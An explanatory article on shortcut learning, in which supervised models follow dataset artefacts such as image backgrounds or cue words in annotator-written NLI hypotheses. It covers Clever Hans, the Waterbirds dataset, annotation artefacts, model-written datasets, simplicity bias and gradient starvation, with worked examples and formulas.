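# Shortcut learning: why supervised models follow dataset artefacts instead of the intended task, and how this is diagnosed

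## What is shortcut learning?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model predicts the labels in its training data using a rule other than the one its designers intended. The model scores well on ordinary tests because the rule works on data like the training data, but the rule fails when the accidental pattern behind it breaks. For example, an image classifier may identify cows by the grass they stand on and fail on a cow at the beach. The problem occurs in image recognition, language processing and medicine, where one pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise hospitals. It has several names, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities working on "simplicity bias", "shortcut learning" and the "Clever Hans effect" share a goal but mostly cite their own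 members.

Clever Hans was a horse whose owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, showed him around Germany in the early 1900s. Von Osten would ask an arithmetic question and Hans would tap out the answer with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then discovered that questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and straightened up with a small jerk of the head when Hans reached the right number of taps. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Von Osten did not know he was giving these signals. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also needed a questioner who knew the answer, as Beran recounts in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (2012).

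The most telling tests made the correct answer differ from the number of taps signalled by the questioner's posture. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes asking the horse to add 3 and 4, then staying bent until the fourteenth tap. Hans tapped 14, and twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. In an ordinary demonstration, adding the numbers and tapping until the questioner straightens up both give 7, so no number of ordinary demonstrations could have shown which rule Hans was following.

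### Some terms from machine learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "waterbird". A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels. The training loss of a model f on n examples is its average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on a single example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Training lowers this average, which depends on the model's outputs but not on how it arrives at them.

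Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training. They usually split one pool of data at random, so the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and were collected the same way. This is an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs from another country or sketches instead of photographs.

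Many current models get most of their training before anyone gives them a particular task. In this stage, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, and an image model learns from a large general collection of pictures. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on examples of one task. A prompt is the text a user gives to a finished language model. It may include demonstrations, worked examples from which the model infers the task without further training.

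Much of the evidence for shortcut learning in language tasks comes from natural language inference (NLI). The model receives a premise, such as "A man is asleep on a bench", and predicts whether it entails a hypothesis ("A man is resting"), contradicts it ("The man is running") or leaves it open ("The man is old"). The best-known NLI datasets contain artefacts, such as a correlation between negation words and the contradiction label.

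### Stars, moons and four classes of rule

Much later work starts from the account that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a model could follow into four classes, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones.
2. Rules that get the training data right. Some of these fit accidents of the particular training examples and fail on new examples of the same kind.
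3. Rules that also pass an in-distribution test. Shortcuts belong here, because they pass this test and fail on out-of-distribution ones.
4. The intended rule, which passes out-of-distribution tests as well.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate these classes of rule with a toy experiment. They generated 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the other two. The rule "answer star whenever there is a white pixel" is useless because moons have white pixels too. At least three better rules separate stars from moons in the training images and in any new images made the same way: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller.

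A network with three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, reached 100% accuracy on the training images. It had learned to classify the shapes by their location, so on 2,000 new images with the shapes placed anywhere on the canvas, its accuracy was 51.0%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a second, convolutional network on the same data. It applies the same small filters across the whole picture and, in this version, averages the results, which discards most information about where things are. It scored 100% on both sets. The training images were the same, so the difference came from the networks. The perfect score does not quite establish that the second network learned shape, because an out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut relies on. This test moved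 the shapes without changing their size, so a rule that counts white pixels would also have scored 100%.

### A worked example: Waterbirds

In real data, a shortcut usually works for most examples but not all. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset with this property, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and placed them on backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

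The 4,795 training images fall into four groups by label and background. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper that uses the same data, gives the group sizes. The table shows two rules applied to these groups. The background rule predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water, regardless of the bird. The bird rule is hypothetical, uses only the bird, and is wrong on 8% of the images in every group.

| Group | Training images | Background rule | Bird rule |
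|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 92% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 92% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 92% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 92% |
| All images | 4,795 | 95.0% | 92% |

The background rule gets 4,555 images right and 240 wrong. The bird rule gets about 384 wrong, but anyone who wanted a bird classifier would still choose it. The 240 images the background rule gets wrong are conflict examples, on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, as posture and arithmetic did when Pfungst stayed bent until the count reached 14. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is 0% for the background rule and 92% for the bird rule, so the bird rule ranks higher, as a designer would want, even though the background rule has the higher average accuracy.

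Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their test set, so each kind of bird appeared as often on land as on water. A rule that labels birds by their background would get exactly half of these images right. When computing averages, they weighted the groups by their share of the training set to show the result an ordinary in-distribution test would have given.

Their results for a real pretrained image network, fine-tuned in the standard way, show how little such an average reveals. After one pass through the training data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group, close to the background rule. After 300 passes, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group, so it still failed on two in five images of that kind. The worst-group score had risen by more than 53 points, while the average had risen by only 3.5.

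### Overfitting, leakage and random error

Unlike an overfitted model, a model that relies on a shortcut does well on new examples from the same source as its training data. In-distribution tests are designed to catch overfitting, where a model has memorised details of its training examples and does badly on new ones. More data of the same kind normally reduces overfitting, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that shortcut opportunities do not go away just because a dataset grows.

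A model can overfit its training data and learn a shortcut at the same time. After 300 passes through the training data, the Waterbirds network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still got 40% wrong in its worst group at test time. The likely reason, according to Delzer and Bender, is that a model can easily overfit a handful of exceptions, so including them in the training set does not stop it from learning the shortcut. The network can memorise the 56 images and still use the background to classify new ones.

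Data leakage means that training uses information that will be missing when the model makes real predictions. For example, copies of the same photograph may be in both the training and the test set, or a model may predict yearly salary from a table that includes monthly salary. The test score is then a wrong estimate of performance even on new data from the same source. By contrast, the background rule's 95% is an accurate estimate for new pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, and is misleading only when applied to something else. Leakage and shortcut learning can overlap, as when a clinic stamps scans after the diagnosis and a classifier learns to read the stamp.

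The bird rule's 8% error is random and falls evenly on all four groups, but a shortcut's errors are concentrated in the conflict examples. Anyone who knows the shortcut can therefore predict which images the model will get wrong, which makes the failure testable. Because the errors are concentrated, so is the harm they can do, even when the overall error rate is small.

### A near tie that the data cannot break

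The underlying problem is that the intended rule and some other rule fit the training data about equally well, so their losses are nearly the same. Training responds only to the loss, so the data alone cannot make the network favour the intended rule. Which rule it learns depends instead on the details of its training or on its design, such as the wiring of the network in the stars and moons example.

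D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equivalent scores on held-out data from the training distribution. To detect this, they repeat the training, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights. They then run stress tests, which check specific behaviours that in-distribution tests don't cover. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models that had scored alike in distribution performed differently on the stress tests. The spread between runs matters more than any drop in the scores, because a defect forced by the training data should appear in every run.

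D'Amour and colleagues separate such ties from what they call structural failures, in which the shortcut feature improves in-distribution accuracy. For example, a doctor may have marked a medical image using information that isn't in the image itself. The best possible predictor on that data has to use the mark.

The worked example above is narrowly a structural conflict, because the background rule makes 240 errors and the bird rule makes 384. A bird rule with an error rate below 5% would have beaten the background rule. A network that recognised every bird correctly would tie exactly with one that read the background and memorised the 240 exceptions, since neither would make any training errors. Whether a dataset presents a tie or a structural conflict therefore depends partly on how well the model can recognise the intended feature and how much it can memorise. Adopting the intended rule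 lowers in-distribution accuracy in a structural conflict, but not in a true tie.

### Spurious for what purpose?

Whether the link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, as researchers usually describe it, depends on how the classifier will be used. The link is spurious if the classifier should also work on birds in zoos or rescue centres. An app that names birds for people on walks could reasonably use it, because gulls do spend more time near water than woodpeckers do.

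In statistics the word has a narrower meaning, and a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect a causal relation between the two things. For example, brightness at night and the range of the tides are correlated because the moon drives both, so brightness predicts the tides fairly well without causing them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show that machine-learning researchers rarely use the term this way. They reviewed 287 papers and recorded why each treated a correlation as bad. Some 44% cited generalisation beyond the training data, 36% relevance to the task, 28% harm and 18% what a human would use, with some papers giving more than one reason. Only 4% relied on causality. Even the most common reason is incomplete, because papers seldom specify which data a correlation should generalise to. No correlation holds in every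 conceivable dataset, so without that detail all of them would count as spurious.

Formal definitions have the same difficulty. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between the label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. The attribute does predict the label in the training set, so the definition must refer to other data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that choose the best algorithm for a problem, specifies that the other data is the data encountered in deployment. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none.

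This definition is precise, but it fits structural failures better than ties. In the star-and-moon images, shape fully determines the label and location adds no information, so location would not count as spurious, even though the network relied on it and failed. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) is probably right that the field still lacks a unified formal definition.

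Researchers disagree most sharply about which correlations are spurious in language tasks. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single feature, such as one word, and the label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear under negation or in sarcasm, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. Eisenstein (2022) responds in *Informativeness and Invariance* with an example where two such correlations differ. If reviewers who happen to like pizza write "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who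 use "amazing" as an insult.

Eisenstein's view is the better guide to which correlations will fail in use, because the test proposed by Gardner and colleagues treats the two words the same. But Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is just to sort reviews. They object to treating it as evidence that a machine understands language, so their strict standard also depends on a purpose. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain, and that knowledge has to come from people because the labels do not contain it.

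## How do artefacts get into the data?

Anything in the collection process that varies with the label can introduce an artefact. In medical images, the artefact may come from the hospital or the scanner. In language datasets, it often comes from the people who write the examples, as in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI).

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how SNLI was collected. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were shown captions of photos without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption served as the premise, and the new ones as an entailed, a neutral and a contradicting hypothesis. For the caption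 "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, split almost evenly between the three labels. Most of the labels are right. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the original author 91% of the time. The artefacts in SNLI are therefore patterns across examples rather than labelling mistakes. Each hypothesis can be a valid contradiction of its premise while the contradictions as a group share words that the other hypotheses lack.

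### Strategies and cue words

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for such words in SNLI and MultiNLI, a later dataset that applies the same writing task to premises from several genres. They suggest that workers used a few strategies to write quickly. For an entailed sentence, a worker could make the caption vaguer, changing "a dog" to "an animal" or "three people" to "at least two people". For a neutral one, the worker could add a detail that the caption neither supports nor rules out, such as a person's height or a reason for the action. For a contradiction, the worker could negate the caption or say that the people in it were asleep, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" probably became a cue for contradiction because so many of the photos show dogs.

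| Label | Cue words in SNLI | Cue words in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, animal | some, something, sometimes, various |
| Neutral | tall, first, sad, favorite | because, popular, many |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, cat | never, no, nothing |

Gururangan and colleagues inferred the strategies from the finished sentences, without observing the workers. But the example in the instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"), so it may have prompted some of these strategies.

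To rank the words, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word carries no information about the label. With three equally common labels, it equals log(3 × p(label | word)), so it depends only on the share of the word's appearances that have that label. A word that occurs once in the dataset would get the highest possible score. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing PMI. The word that occurs once then has counts of 101, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its PMI is close to zero.

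Sentence length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments, but in 0.2% of the other pairs.

No single word would get a classifier very far, since even the commonest of the top five contradiction words in SNLI appears in only 3.2% of contradictions. Together the cues are much stronger. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres that also appear in the training data and 52.3% on genres that do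 not, where the most common label gets about 35%. The cues therefore carry over from one genre to another, which makes sense if they come from the writing task and not from the subject matter. (A later section takes up tests with part of the input missing as a general method.)

They then divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. DIIN, the best of three NLI models they tested with both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. DIIN must have used the premise to some extent, because fastText got every hard example wrong by definition. The gap suggests that DIIN also relied on cues in the hypothesis, although some hard examples may simply be more difficult.

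Deleting the easy examples from the dataset would not solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, the remaining sentences with "no" would mostly be neutral or entailed, so the word would become a cue for those labels instead.

### Habits of individual writers

Many workers used the same strategies in SNLI, but a single prolific writer can also leave a pattern in the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Only 84 people wrote the 5,457 OpenBookQA questions in the study, and one of them wrote 24%.

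Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to identify the author of each example. It identified the most prolific CommonsenseQA writers well, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1). Adding an author ID to the input also raised accuracy in answering OpenBookQA questions from 52.2% to 56.4%.

Geva and colleagues next tested the model on writers absent from the training data. For five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. These writers might just have asked harder questions, so the researchers also tested the five most prolific writers in each dataset. They moved 10% to 30% of a writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's other examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA,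 which would not have happened if the questions were simply harder.

In MultiNLI this made little difference. Its 380 writers shared the work more evenly, and BERT did poorly at telling them apart. A classifier can still correctly label more than half of MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone, so most of the dataset's cues probably come from habits the writers had in common.

### Examples in the instructions

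One source of shared habits is the instructions that all the writers read. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, and identified the most common short word pattern in the examples each dataset's writers were given. On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and about 61% of the collected data. In MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, all three examples of questions about duration began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions that the writers produced.

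"How long" is also a natural way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions from the MC-TACO instructions, with or without the examples. "How long" made up 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For Quoref, a dataset about working out what a text refers to, the share of "What is the name" questions was 32% with examples and 8% without. The experiment is tiny, but it separates the effect of the examples from people's ordinary phrasing.

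These patterns narrow the range of questions, so a model can do well on the test without learning the wider task. They differ from the cue words in SNLI because "how long" does not reveal the answer. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on questions with the dominant pattern, such as "how many yards" and "how many field goals". It scored 75.7 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all of DROP, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the earlier low score came from the gap in its training data rather than from harder questions.

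### Model-written datasets

Researchers now often use language models to write examples because the models are cheaper and faster than crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this avoids the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the original SNLI instructions and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone and checked 300 labels from each dataset by hand.

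| Author of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7b | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2 70b | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4 produced the most accurate labels and the strongest artefacts, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Many of the cues resemble those in the human-written hypotheses. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new human ones. Other cues come from the prompt, such as "There" for entailment and "couch" for contradiction in Mistral's data. In a longer account of the experiment, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak report that ten words are enough to classify more than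 60% of the hypotheses from any of the three models.

Proebsting and Poliak's setup may have encouraged repetition. They used a single prompt, and the models handled each premise separately, so the models could not follow the rule Bowman and colleagues gave their workers against reusing sentences. The models also date from 2023. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that a model with 3 billion parameters often copied part of the premise for an entailment or added a negation for a contradiction, while one with 540 billion wrote more varied sentences. But GPT-4's results show that a more capable model does not necessarily leave fewer cues.

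Some recent benchmarks have the same problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) checked 14 of them with a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs correct medical answers with false ones from a language model, and 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA and has inherited the artefact.

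### How small biases make words predictive

Gardner and colleagues regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, and they argue on statistical grounds that such correlations are almost unavoidable. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. In a competency problem with two labels, each label applies to half of the examples that contain any given word.

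Now suppose a writer draws sentences from a perfectly balanced pool, but discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. All the positive reviews with "amazing" survive, and a share 1 − r of the negative ones do. The share of positive labels among the surviving reviews with "amazing" is therefore

½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This share is 52.6% if r is 0.1 and 100% if r is 1. Gardner and colleagues consider this procedure a reasonable approximation of the outcome, though they do not believe people write this way. Collecting more data from the same writers does not help, because the observed share settles at 1/(2 − r) instead of ½. More writers help only if their biases differ enough to cancel out, but the instructions can push them all in the same direction.

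To find the affected words in a real dataset, they compute a z-statistic for each word and label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances that carry the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is ⅓ in SNLI. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and many would look biased by chance under an ordinary test. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, so a word counts as biased only if z exceeds about 4.96.

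If a word appears 10,000 times, with 36% of those occurrences in contradictions, the standard error is √(0.222 / 10,000) = 0.0047, so z = (0.360 − 0.333) / 0.0047 ≈ 5.7, which is over the threshold. The table shows how the result depends on n.

| Appearances (n) | z if 36% carry the label | Share needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 40.7% |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 35.7% |
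| 100,000 | 17.9 | 34.1% |

This test picks out many words that a PMI ranking misses. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z-statistics for neutral hypotheses, though they are very common words and only slightly skewed towards that label. A high z-statistic is evidence that a correlation exists, but not that it is large. In a dataset with three labels, like SNLI, a word that goes with one label 34.1% of the time is almost useless by itself for predicting the label.

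Gardner and colleagues tested whether words that correlate with a label affect trained models. They gave a model fine-tuned on SNLI one word at a time, with no other text, and compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for each label with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for words in the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. It had clearly learned the correlations, though it may treat a word differently in a sentence than alone.

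### Can every word be balanced away?

In his reply, Eisenstein argues that Gardner and colleagues put too much of the blame on annotators, because these correlations also arise without any bias. He considers reviews that combine a positive or negative adjective with a plain or negated verb, as in "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing". Negation is uninformative about the label only if positive and negative reviews use it equally often, and the adjectives are uninformative only if exactly half of all reviews are negated. Real reviews don't meet these conditions, and a realistic grammar would add many more. He concludes that a correlation between a word and the label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation.

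Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that balancing single words across labels can leave artefacts in word combinations, while balancing every combination removes the signal a model needs to learn. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so single words are balanced. A model can still memorise the word pairs, learn that "very good" is positive and get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs too would require a negative "very good" for every positive one, leaving nothing to learn. The same holds for longer texts once every combination of words is balanced.

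Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People usually leave most of the context unstated, and a reader needs default assumptions to fill it in, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less. They do not, however, want models to use social stereotypes as defaults. They accept that partial balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, which a later section examines.

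These replies show that removing every single-word correlation from a dataset is unrealistic, and for training data not obviously desirable. They are less persuasive about test data, where even a genuine regularity can hide whether a model has the ability being tested. For example, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so the correct answer is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that their six surface features are enough to classify 69% of its answers correctly as true or false without the question.

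## Why does training favour the shortcut?

Networks learn by gradient descent, which usually starts from small weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The adjustments shrink as the loss falls, so the rule a network learns depends heavily on which features lower the loss fastest. Even in a model with only two weights, the shortcut can become dominant when the intended feature predicts every label.

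### A model with two weights

Suppose every training example has a label y, either +1 or −1, an intended feature x₁ = y and a shortcut feature x₂ = 3y. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the shortcut is three times as large. The model computes a score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if f is positive and −1 if f is negative. Its margin on an example is m = yf, which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. Here m = w₁ + 3w₂ for every example.

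Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is the two-label version of the cross-entropy loss used for most classifiers. With learning rate η, each step changes the weights by

Δw₁ = η / (1 + e^m) and Δw₂ = 3η / (1 + e^m).

The second weight always grows three times as fast as the first. If both start at zero, then w₁ = c and w₂ = 3c, where c grows during training. For an example with label +1, the score is c × 1 + 3c × 3 = 10c. The shortcut supplies nine tenths of this score because its feature and its weight are each three times as large as the other feature and weight.

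For a conflict example with label +1 and a shortcut value of −3, the score is c − 9c = −8c, so the model predicts −1. Further training increases c without changing the ratio, which makes the model more confident in the wrong prediction.

The weight on a shortcut can grow faster at the start than the weight on the intended feature, even if the shortcut is sometimes wrong. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction α of examples, the average first step for its weight is proportional to 3(2α − 1), compared with 1 for the intended feature, so the shortcut leads whenever α is above two thirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for very wide networks, βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, where βˢ and βᶜ replace the 3 and the 1. The main accounts of shortcut learning disagree about what gives a feature this kind of advantage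 in a real network and why the advantage lasts.

### Simplicity bias

One possible explanation is that the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the labels as well as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, because all its positive examples lie on one side of a gap. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

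In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one linear feature and 49 more complex "5-slab" features, each enough on its own to predict every label. The networks relied only on the linear feature. Shuffling its values between examples, which breaks its link with the label, reduced their performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear one was missing.

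Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Simplicity bias can even lower in-distribution accuracy, because networks may use a simple feature when a more complex one predicts better. In another dataset, the linear feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict them all. The networks had enough data to learn a complex feature, but they still used only the linear one and scored about 95%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. All of these datasets are artificial, however, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are the simple ones.

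Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer relies on the linear feature in a simplified version of their data, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) generalised the result in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. A more recent proof, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), covers training from start to finish on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

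They train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computing each step from a small batch of new examples, so memorisation plays no part in the result. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially fast. By the time the network would have learned the intended rule if there were no shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and close to 0% on conflict examples. But the proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With λ fixed, preliminary simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the intended rule in a separate group of units, while keeping the shortcut.

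It is less clear why simple features have an advantage. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions. If so, part of the bias exists before training begins. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to finding the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to list the labels given that rule.

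For example, correcting the errors of a shortcut that is wrong on 5% of the examples takes about 0.29 bits per example. If the intended rule makes no errors but takes 10,000 more bits to describe, its total description is shorter only with more than about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut also makes no errors in the training data, the intended rule's total stays longer however many examples there are. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly synthetic data moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. On this account, more data can also lead a model to use a complex cue that fits the training data but is unreliable elsewhere.

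### Gradient starvation

Learning the shortcut first is harmful mainly because cross-entropy loss then slows learning of the intended feature. In the two-weight model, each weight update is multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m), which falls towards zero as the margin m grows. With a learning rate of 1, the first step takes the weights to 0.5 and 1.5 and the margin to 5. The factor drops from 0.5 to 0.007, so the examples now contribute almost nothing to learning the intended feature. Without the shortcut, the margin after one step would be 0.5 and the factor 0.38, more than fifty times larger.

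*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave it a formal definition. They treat a very wide network as approximately linear in its weights, a simplification based on what is called the neural tangent kernel, and break down what it learns into separate directions, or features. Feature j has a strength sⱼ, and the fully trained network has a response zⱼ* to it. Feature i starves feature j if

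dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

so that strengthening feature i weakens the network's final response to feature j. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength if the training examples contain some of both.

If confident answers stop the learning, keeping the network's outputs small should let it learn the weaker feature too. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the squared size of the outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. They used images of handwritten digits in red or green, where the colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier using only the digit's shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% for the standard network and 68.4% for the penalised one.

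The penalised network still used colour. Both networks scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, which means both followed the colour. But the penalised network was less confident, and when the image also contained a digit, the shape usually outweighed the colour. This fits the starvation account well, though Pezeshki and colleagues chose the penalty's settings using the test distribution, so the method's score overstates what it would achieve on an unknown shortcut.

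### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) vary how informative a feature is independently of how easy it is to use, two properties that neither the number of boundary pieces nor the strength sⱼ separates. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They control availability mainly by multiplying the feature by a constant, but can also reduce it by passing the feature through several layers of a random network.

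A correlated shortcut can carry real information, so even the best possible classifier may use it to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's reliance on it. When the shortcut and the intended feature were both 90% predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was only 85% predictive but was amplified 64 times as much as the intended feature, networks were still biased towards it, and the bias grew with the number of layers.

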